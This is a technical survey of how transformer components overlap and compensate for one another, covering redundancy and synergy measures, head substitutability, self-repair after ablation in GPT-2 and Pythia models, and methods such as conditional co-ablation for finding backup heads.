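The interaction between two components can change when we remove a third. Aghilar and colleagues prove that a single number for each pair can hide this change. In their example, the right answer is 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and the experimenter replaces any missing bits with random values. The average squared error is 0 with all three bits and ½ with fewer. If the third bit is present, removing one or both of the others raises the error by ½, so their interaction is −½. If the third bit is missing, removing the others doesn't change the error, so their interaction is 0. Standard interaction scores reduce these two cases to one number per pair, whose size is either 0 or ¼, depending on the score.

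Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much a component helps when the experimenter restores it in different contexts, where a context is the set of other components still present. They define:

unique = smallest gain in any context

redundant = gain when the component is alone − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when the component is alone

For the arrangements in the earlier table, this gives:

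| Arrangement | Gain alone | Gain with the other present | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel spares | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parts in series | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate contributions of half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The method was applied to ten attention heads in GPT-2-small, on prompts like the one in which Mary hands John an apple. Ten heads allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to test all of them. Earlier research had assigned these heads roles, and two of the roles, *duplicate-token* and *induction*, can help detect that a name has appeared before. The pair with these roles had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs that combined an induction head with a head that suppresses the repeated name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. Both results fit the assigned roles, since the duplicate-token and induction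 heads could replace each other, while the induction and suppressing heads work in sequence.

Pairs of heads with the same role showed more synergy than redundancy on average, although Aghilar and colleagues describe such pairs as dominated by redundancy. Pairs of heads that copy the name to the output averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and pairs that suppress the repeated name averaged 0.200 and 0.039. The same pair can have positive values for both because each value is the largest found in any context.

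Using the largest and smallest values is also the method's main weakness. An extreme result may come from a context in which most of the other heads are missing and the network is behaving abnormally. Testing every context is impossible for large sets of components, and a sample that misses the least favourable context makes a component look more unique than it is.

We can check methods like these on networks whose structure we know. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a system with known redundant, replaceable and synergistic parts. A program removed some of the parts, observed the results and learned to predict the effects of removals it hadn't tried. It identified the redundant and replaceable parts but did not reliably identify the synergistic ones. Increasing the number of pairs it tested from 4 to 56 raised the rank correlation between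 predicted and actual damage from 0.629 to 0.883.

### Can one part replace another?

Removing components shows that something else may be doing their job, but not which component could take over. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, test this directly. They delete one attention head, multiply the output of another head in the same layer by a number between 0 and 3, and choose the number that brings the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. Their measure, *conditional functional substitutability*, is:

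S = 1 − (damage left after the best rescaling of the substitute) ÷ (damage from deletion)

Damage here is the KL divergence from the intact model. If deleting a head causes a divergence of 0.010 and turning up another head reduces it to 0.004, then S = 0.6. A value of 1 means that the substitute repaired all the damage, and 0 means that it didn't help.

Chen and colleagues deleted heads from a 12-layer image classifier and ranked five possible substitutes for each one, both by S and by the similarity of their weights, attention patterns or outputs. Over 861 such rankings, the similarity measures' average correlations with S ranged from −0.005 to 0.018, so similarity did not predict which head would be the best substitute.

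This can't be true of exact copies, because if two heads always have the same output, doubling one replaces the other perfectly and S is 1. The heads in this model were presumably too different for similarity to be informative. Near-identical outputs are still good evidence that one head can replace another, but moderate similarity isn't.

The best substitute for a head also changed with the input. Across 32 images, the most common best substitute was typically best for only 31% of them, and we would expect about 30% if the best of the five were random for each image. But the choice was not just noise, because it stayed the same 83% of the time after a slight change to an image's colours and 50% of the time after a horizontal flip, compared with 17% for two different images. A head may therefore have a good substitute for each input without having one that works for all of them, which is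 closer to degeneracy than to a spare copy.

S measures how much damage another head can repair when the experimenter chooses the substitute and its strength separately for each input, using the intact model's answer as a guide. With this much freedom, even a poor substitute can repair some of the damage. When Chen and colleagues chose the best substitute for each input, the average recovery was 0.37. Choosing substitutes in other ways, including at random, gave 0.20 to 0.26 with the same freedom to adjust the strength. More than half of the recovery therefore didn't depend on choosing the best substitute. An S of 0.2 is hard to interpret without comparing it with the recovery from substitutes chosen in other ways, such as at random.

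Even if S is high for several pairs, we may not be able to remove all the replaceable heads together, since two of them might need the same substitute. To test joint removal, Chen and colleagues tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 heads in the last layer of an image classifier. When they kept the best 6 for each image, the model gave its original answer 99.6% of the time, and the divergence was 0.013. Keeping the 6 that a standard importance score ranked highest gave a divergence of 0.051. The remaining heads can therefore preserve the model's output much better than an importance ranking suggests, if we can find the right ones for each image.

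### Substitutes in larger models

Chen and colleagues also measured S in three families of models of different sizes. For each deleted head they took the best substitute in the same layer. Larger models usually have more heads per layer, and the best of many candidates tends to beat the best of a few, so they repeated the calculation with only two candidates:

| Model | Parameters | Best of all candidates | Best of two |
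|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 5.7 million | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| ViT Large | 304 million | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BERT Tiny | 4.4 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERT Large | 335 million | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.8 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 |

In all three families, a head in the largest model had a better substitute than one in the smallest. For the image models, most of the increase came from having more heads to choose from, because the score with two candidates rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. In Qwen2.5, the two-candidate score rose from 0.16 to 0.27, so the individual substitutes also improved.

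These models differ in more than size, so Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, changing one dimension at a time. Increasing the width from 576 to 1,152, and the number of heads per layer from 9 to 18, raised the best-substitute score from 0.188 to 0.252. Deeper models predicted text better, but depth had no consistent effect on the score, which was 0.241 with 9 layers, 0.213 with 12 and 0.215 with 18.

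They also kept the width, depth and number of parameters fixed and divided each layer's attention into 6, 12 or 24 heads:

| Heads per layer | Validation loss | Best of all candidates | Best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.571 | 0.201 | 0.141 |
| 12 | 3.575 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| 24 | 3.578 | 0.258 | 0.137 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the model whose heads were hardest to replace had the lowest loss, which fits the idea that it wasted less of its capacity on duplication. But the losses differ by only 0.2%, and the number of heads could affect them for other reasons. With two candidate substitutes, the score doesn't rise with the number of heads, so the increase in the third column probably comes from having more candidates to choose from. These tests also don't show that a model will compensate for losing a head, even when it has many good substitutes, because the experimenter had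 to find the substitute and amplify it.

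## Measuring how much the rest of the network compensates

A network compensates for a lost component if its other parts offset some of the effect of losing it, without the experimenter's help. We measure this compensation, which many papers call *self-repair*, by subtracting the actual effect from the effect we would expect if nothing else in the network changed.

### The indirect-object circuit

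The standard example is the two-name task that Li and Janson used, called *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The main ones work in sequence:

1. *Duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before.
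2. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", the subject (S) of the second clause.
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two *negative heads* counteract the name movers by lowering the logit for "Mary". In the intact model, the correct name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it is higher on 99.3% of prompts.

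Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages on similar sentences about unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began raising the logit for "Mary". They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled name movers, but the others behaved differently. Two, for example, copied both names equally. Because of these differences, the group is closer to a case of degeneracy than to a set of spare copies.

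The size of the drop depends on the prompts and the kind of ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads and measured a drop of 0.28, or 11% of the original 2.57.

### Direct and total effects

A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit. Because the final list of activations is a sum of the components' outputs, we can calculate this without ablating anything. We take the component's output, divide it by the intact run's normalisation factor, and convert the result to logits. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when we ablate the component and let later components recompute their outputs.

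Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define compensation as the gap between the two:

compensation = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This formula is unreliable for early layers, whose components often add almost nothing directly to the answer's logit but supply information that later components need. If an early head has a direct effect of 0.1 and removing it lowers the logit by 2, the formula gives −1.9. The rest of the network may have prevented a larger loss, but we can't tell, because the direct effect is a poor estimate of the loss that would occur without compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026)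 argues that this limitation is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and applied resample ablation to one whole layer at a time. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

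In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrew its severed heads. They also found that some late MLP layers, which lower the answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

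At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance between prompts, which means that the amount of compensation on each prompt was closely related to the direct effect removed. The figure is not the share of the loss that the model recovered, since a network that restored exactly half the loss on every prompt would score 100%.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2-small learned to compensate because of *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it might still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favours networks that still work when this happens, but they didn't test this.

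Rushing and Nanda's *iterative inference* hypothesis explains compensation without relying on damage during training. It proposes that each layer reduces the error remaining in the prediction that the current activations represent. If one head fails to copy a name, a later head that can also copy names receives activations without the name and adds it. In support, they found heads that contribute less when the experimenter adds their own output to their input, as we would expect if that output signals that the contribution has already been made. However, the network did not seem to compensate for heads that track the previous token or continue repeated sequences, so the hypothesis probably covers only some of a network's functions.

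### How consistent compensation is

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested only factual prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used ordinary text, up to a million tokens for each model. Because a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, the rest of the network partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers.

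Compensation varied widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect on a token did not predict the loss from removing the head. A network that recovers 70% of a loss on average may therefore recover none of it on a particular prompt.

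### Rescaling that looks like repair

Some of the measured compensation comes from the final normalisation layer. In Pythia-160M, no head or neuron comes after the last layer's attention heads, because the heads and neurons in each layer run in parallel. The effect of removing one of these heads should therefore equal its direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda still found a difference.

The gap comes from rescaling, which usually enlarges the remaining contributions when one is missing. If normalisation divides the final list of activations by S before the removal and by S′ after it, then:

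change in the logit = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original logit + (S ÷ S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S ÷ S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The compensation formula gives 0.19, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

The measured effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Removing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M reduced the normalisation factor on 91% of the tokens tested with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could raise the right answer's logit even when the head had been helping.

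Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating this figure as precise. To avoid extreme values, they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Clipping can make noise look like an effect. For example, token values of 150% and −150% average 0%, but clipping changes them to 100% and 0%, which average 50%.

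Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for normalisation in four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights: it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Because normalisation's share varies widely between studies, a tester should repeat the ablation with the normalisation factor fixed at its intact value. Gong and colleagues report that fixing the factor made backup heads easier to identify.

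### Suppression that eases off

Compensation can also come from a *counterweight*, a component that already opposes another component in the intact network and opposes it less when the other is weakened. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a compensation of 0.7 even though no other component has taken over the early one's function.

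Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way in the last layer of several models. When they removed one head from Llama-7B, the most helpful of that layer's 11,008 neurons offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out, so these few neurons are only part of the explanation.

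The negative heads in the indirect-object circuit are the best-understood counterweights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them on ordinary text and found that it works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more probable.

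To test this account, they disabled everything the head did except these steps, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head lowers the model's average loss because a word that has just appeared is often the wrong guess.

In the indirect-object task, however, the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the negative heads lower the logit for "Mary". Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" that reaches the negative heads, so they suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the removal, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads account for much of the rest and work by a different mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent backups are usually counterweights too (see the next section).

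### Accounting for the whole loss

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide compensation into these sources. They remove *retrieval heads*, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and measure five changes in the logit difference between the two names:

- The *deficit* is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make.
- *Released suppression* is the reduction in the opposition from copy-suppression heads.
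- The *backup response* is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and layers of neurons.
- *Normalisation* is the change that these direct contributions don't explain.
- *Harm* is the fall in the model's final logit difference.

These are related by:

harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The equation always holds, apart from tiny numerical errors, because normalisation is defined as whatever is left over. So the fact that it holds doesn't show that the heads are in the right groups. If the experimenter misses a suppressing head, for example, the drop in its suppression is counted as part of the backup response.

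In GPT-2-XL, removing the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The suppressing heads had lowered the intact model's logit difference by 0.41, so little suppression remained to be released. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

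### Comparing models of different sizes

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on six Pythia models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed heads gradually and estimated the harm to each model at a deficit of 0.5 logits. Removing the same number of heads from each would have made the comparison unfair, because the top ten contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model.

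At that deficit, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, so its logit difference ended slightly higher than before the damage. Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits, so it restored only about 0.12.

They then chose ablations that would cause a deficit of about 0.8 logits and tested them on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of this table is (deficit − harm) ÷ deficit:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Share restored |
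|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models recovered the whole loss, and the three larger ones recovered less than half. Most of the decline in recovery occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights. Each size has only one trained model, so we can't tell how much of this pattern would hold after retraining.

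Part of the explanation is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact models, the suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B. But this can't explain the results for the 1B and 1.4B models, which released almost no suppression in this test and recovered through their backup response.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. They converted the activations after each layer into logits and measured the right name's lead over the wrong name. In the four smaller models, this lead rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. In training checkpoints from four of the models, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, but nobody intervened in the training, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other.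 The overshoot also disappears if we compare the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name.

A model's backups can be important even when the net backup response is small. Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing retrieval heads while fixing the outputs of selected backup heads at their values in the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond. In Pythia-12B, this increased the harm by 0.30 logits, even though the attention heads' net contribution to the backup response had been only 0.07. The net contribution may have been small because harmful changes in some heads cancelled helpful changes in others.

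In Pythia-1B, one backup head supplied at least 90% of the helpful attention response on the prompts used to choose the heads. Holding it fixed increased the harm by only 0.10 logits. When Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads fixed, the harm rose by another 0.94 logits and almost exactly matched the deficit. The suppressing heads had probably suppressed less when the backup head couldn't respond. Their released suppression in the table is close to zero, so the table shows which components responded, but not how much each could have compensated if others had failed.

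Chen and colleagues found better substitutes for heads in larger models, but a network may not make full use of such substitutes on its own.

### Quantised and pruned heads

*Quantising* a model saves memory by storing its weights with less precision. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4-bit integers. The heads still worked, but less accurately, so the deficit was how much their direct contribution fell. In Pythia-410M, crudely rounding ten heads caused a deficit of 1.70 logits but only 0.54 logits of harm.

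They then used better rounding and chose the number of heads in each model to bring the deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that remained as harm rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT, a second family of language models, it rose from 41% in the model with 125 million weights to 98% in the model with 6.7 billion. Two of the intermediate Pythia models did not reach a deficit of 0.5 logits, so their results are less comparable.

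Compensation also depends on the kind of damage. Pythia-410M recovered about 45% of the deficit from quantisation but about 110% of a similar deficit from removing heads. We therefore can't use a compensation figure from an ablation experiment to predict how well the same model will recover from quantisation.

The OPT results support only part of the finding for removed heads. Released suppression declined as model size increased, and in the largest model the suppressing heads became slightly stronger after other heads were removed. But both the smallest and largest OPT models compensated substantially as more heads were removed.

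Gupta and colleagues also *pruned* the Pythia models by setting the outputs of half their heads to zero. They searched for sets of heads to remove that included as many of the ten most important retrieval heads as possible. With these sets, compensation declined as model size increased but stayed positive. With random sets, it varied around zero with no steady trend, perhaps because removing half the heads also removes many that could have compensated.

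All these size comparisons use one task with formulaic sentences, in open models that are several years old, the largest with 12 billion weights. The compression tests deliberately spared the suppressing heads. Ordinary quantisation would round the weights of those heads too, so it could damage both the circuit and part of the network's ability to compensate. Anyone planning to compress a large model should therefore test that model with the compression method they intend to use.

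## Finding backups and telling them from parts already at work

A backup that does nothing until another component fails can look exactly like a component that never does anything. Suppose component P adds 2 to the right answer's logit. Two later components, B and N, are equally active, but B affects the answer only when P is missing, and N never affects it. The total contribution to the answer is

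contribution = 2 × [a + (1 − a) × b]

where a and b are 1 if P and B are present and 0 if we have removed them.

| Removed | Contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| N | 2 |
| P | 2 |
| P and N | 2 |
| P and B | 0 |

As long as P is present, removing B or slightly changing its activation has no effect, and the same is true of N. Gong and colleagues use an example like this to prove a limit on scores that examine each component separately in the intact network. If a score uses only a component's activation and the effects of slightly changing or removing it, it can't always tell a dormant backup like B from an irrelevant part like N, so we have to remove P first to distinguish them.

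### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, *conditional co-ablation*, in July 2026:

1. Choose a *primary set*, the components whose failure we want to study.
2. Run the intact network and record its logits.
3. Remove each of the other components in turn and measure how much the logits change.
4. Restore them, remove the whole primary set and record the logits again.
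5. With the primary set still missing, remove each of the other components in turn and measure the change from step 4.
6. For each component, subtract the size of the change in step 3 from the size of the change in step 5.

The size of a change is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities:

size = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, vᵢ is the change in its logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. Suppose a model has two equally likely tokens. If a removal raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the size is 1. If the removal raises both by 1, the probabilities stay the same and the size is 0.

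The subtraction leaves only the growth in a component's importance, so a component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. In the example above, N also scores zero and only B has a positive score.

The main test used the two-name task in GPT-2-small, with the three name-mover heads as the primary set. This table shows how far the logit difference fell from its intact value of 2.57:

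| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads did almost twice as much damage as the two groups' separate effects predict. We would expect this positive interaction if either group can partly replace the other.

### How well the method finds the backups

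Gong and colleagues use the *ROC-AUC* to measure how well a score ranks the backups. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup from the 8 known ones has a higher score than a randomly chosen head from the other 133 candidates. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard importance score calculated from the intact network reached 0.665, and ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone reached 0.603. Step 5 without the subtraction scored lower than the full method, at 0.758, because it also ranks highly the heads that were important all along.

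When there are few backups to find, a ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still contain many errors near the top. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and the top 20 contained about six. The other highly ranked heads aren't necessarily mistakes, since nobody has shown that the eight known backups are the only ones.

The known backups also attend to the right name in the intact model, and their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, so they aren't fully dormant. Ranking heads by this shared activity gave an ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores computed from one component at a time, but GPT-2-small's backups are easier to find than perfectly dormant ones would be.

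The test may be circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. This gave five heads, three of them on the original list, and conditional co-ablation ranked them with an ROC-AUC of 0.983.

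### Removing the wrong heads and freezing the right ones

The known backups' scores depend on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal disrupts the network. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of logit difference and size of the change in the output. With these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC for the known backups was about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with 0.94 when the name movers were used.

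To check whether the backups' response helps the model, Gong and colleagues used a *freezing test*. Like Gupta and colleagues, they fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. Removing the name movers and freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone. Without freezing, removing the name movers had increased the backups' direct contributions by 1.11, so other components probably offset about half of the loss from freezing them.

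Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90, while freezing random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with wide variation. But freezing eight heads chosen by a standard importance score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. A large loss in this test therefore shows that the heads' responses matter to the damaged model, but not that the heads are backups for the name movers.

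The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests with four kinds of primary set, comparing each head's score with the loss from freezing that head on new prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. The method may be useful for listing candidates, but each candidate needs its own freezing test.

### Ablation as a dose

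Conditional co-ablation compares the network with and without the primary set. These two measurements can't show whether a component switched on when the primary set was removed or had been responding to it all along. Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that compensation usually comes from responses that already exist in the intact network.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the *core*. They set the core's activation to a range of values and expressed each one as a dose:

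dose = 2 × (midpoint − new activation) ÷ (partner's activation − normal activation)

The midpoint is halfway between the core's normal activation on a statement and its activation on the partner. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, the possible settings include:

| New activation | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
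| 6 | +1 | normal signal |
| 4 | 0 | no information about the verdict |
| 2 | −1 | signal for the opposite verdict |
| 0 | −2 | stronger signal for the opposite verdict |

Zero ablation of this neuron would therefore remove information and also push the model towards the wrong verdict, an example of the spoofing that Li and Janson described. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the prompts are balanced, but the dose can be extreme when the two normal activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In the experiments, its size reached 5.1.

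At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by a matching amount, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. They propose that this contribution, E, follows a straight line:

E = own + gain × dose

*Own* is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and *gain* is how strongly the component responds to the core. One neuron in Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 at a dose of +1, −0.39 at 0 and about zero at −1. Removing the core's information takes the dose from +1 to 0, which raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40. An ablation study would count this rise as compensation, but the neuron still contributes against the right verdict, only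 less than before.

Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative gain a counterweight, because it pushes against the core's signal. They call one with a positive gain a *relay*, because it passes the signal on.

### Testing the straight line

Ahmad and colleagues applied the formula to 81 *directions* in layers after the core. Most of these are single neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

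The 68 are the directions whose gain differs reliably from zero. A component can pass this test without responding linearly, since one that switches on halfway between +1 and −1 would also have a non-zero average slope. The test could also miss a spare that responds only when the core carries no information, because it might contribute at a dose of 0 but not at +1 or −1, which would give it a slope of zero.

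In a second, more direct test of the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically wrong by 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Sudden switching would usually have produced larger errors in the averages, so this is good evidence for a smooth response.

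It isn't strong evidence that the response is exactly linear. The new doses lay between ones already measured, and joining neighbouring points with straight lines predicted the new responses with about a quarter of the original line's squared error. A curve through the three original points did even better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 directions still fit their lines. The formula is therefore an approximation for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can easily fall outside that range.

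The counts also depend on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. They looked for directions whose output strongly raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth or falsity. This rule could miss backups that work less directly, so the ratio of 52 to 16 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in the whole network.

They also found that directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports their claim that the connections exist before any damage. But a dormant backup would also need a connection to detect the failure, so the result fits both explanations.

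### Three explanations and their curves

We can distinguish the explanations better by weakening a component gradually. This table gives made-up contributions for three kinds of later component, followed by measurements of the known backups in GPT-2-small:

| Strength of the primary component | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare that starts on failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
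| Helper that responds in proportion | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Opponent that relaxes | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Known backups (measured) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

For these measurements, Gong and colleagues scaled down the three name movers together, then removed a backup and recorded how much the logit difference fell. The backups' contribution was positive from the start, rose by nearly the same amount at each step, and more than doubled overall. On average, then, these heads behave like the helper in the second row. The name "backup" is reasonable because these heads matter more after the name movers fail, but they are more like the bridge cables that share a load than a generator that starts in a power cut.

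Ahmad and colleagues, who also tested GPT-2-small, found the same shape of response when they shifted two of the name movers towards the wrong name. Seven of the ten later heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative gains, and they class five of those seven as backups.

A component with a negative gain can still support the right answer. If we treat full removal of the name movers as a dose of 0, the table's last row gives an own value of 0.104 and a gain of −0.057, so the heads help at both doses. Similarly, about a fifth of the 52 counterweights in the true-or-false experiment have positive fitted contributions in the intact model. One of these, a neuron in Mistral, has an own value of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.095 at a dose of 0. That neuron is a backup by the usual definition, even though it also fits the straight-line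 law.

To call a component an opponent, we therefore need to know the sign of its contribution in the intact network as well as its gain. Joint removal isn't enough, because an opponent can produce a positive interaction just as a spare can. In the earlier example, one component adds 1 to the answer's logit and a second responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first lowers the logit by 0.3, removing the second raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The separate effects add up to a rise of 0.4, so the joint damage exceeds their sum by 0.7.

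GPT-2-small has both backup heads and suppressing heads. The strongest gain that Ahmad and colleagues measured in the model, −0.886, belongs to the head that McDougall and colleagues identified as suppressing copied words. The next strongest is −0.127. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads, including the two known suppressing heads, rose by 1.16, so neither backup nor suppression alone accounts for the whole response.

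The data do not rule out spares that start suddenly. Both studies averaged over many prompts, so the average could rise in a straight line even if a head switched on suddenly at a different level of damage on each prompt. Plotting the response on individual prompts would help check this. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component with almost no response in the intact network could become active only under ablation.

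Results for the same head can differ by method. Gong and colleagues present head 6 in layer 10 as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its gain from zero in their main analysis, although they detected gains in all ten heads when they used a different reference for the intact model. Missing and wrong names are different kinds of damage, and a head may respond more to one than the other.

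### Circuits that leave out the backups

Researchers often identify a circuit by looking for components whose removal damages the intact model. This procedure can omit backups, so the circuit may work normally but respond to further damage differently from the whole network. Gong and colleagues measure this difference as:

incompleteness = |loss in the whole model − loss in the circuit alone|

Each loss is the drop in logit difference when the experimenter removes the name movers. To test the circuit alone, the experimenter mean-ablates all heads outside it.

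The circuit without its backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation reduced this to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. The published circuit, which includes the known backups, scored 0.30.

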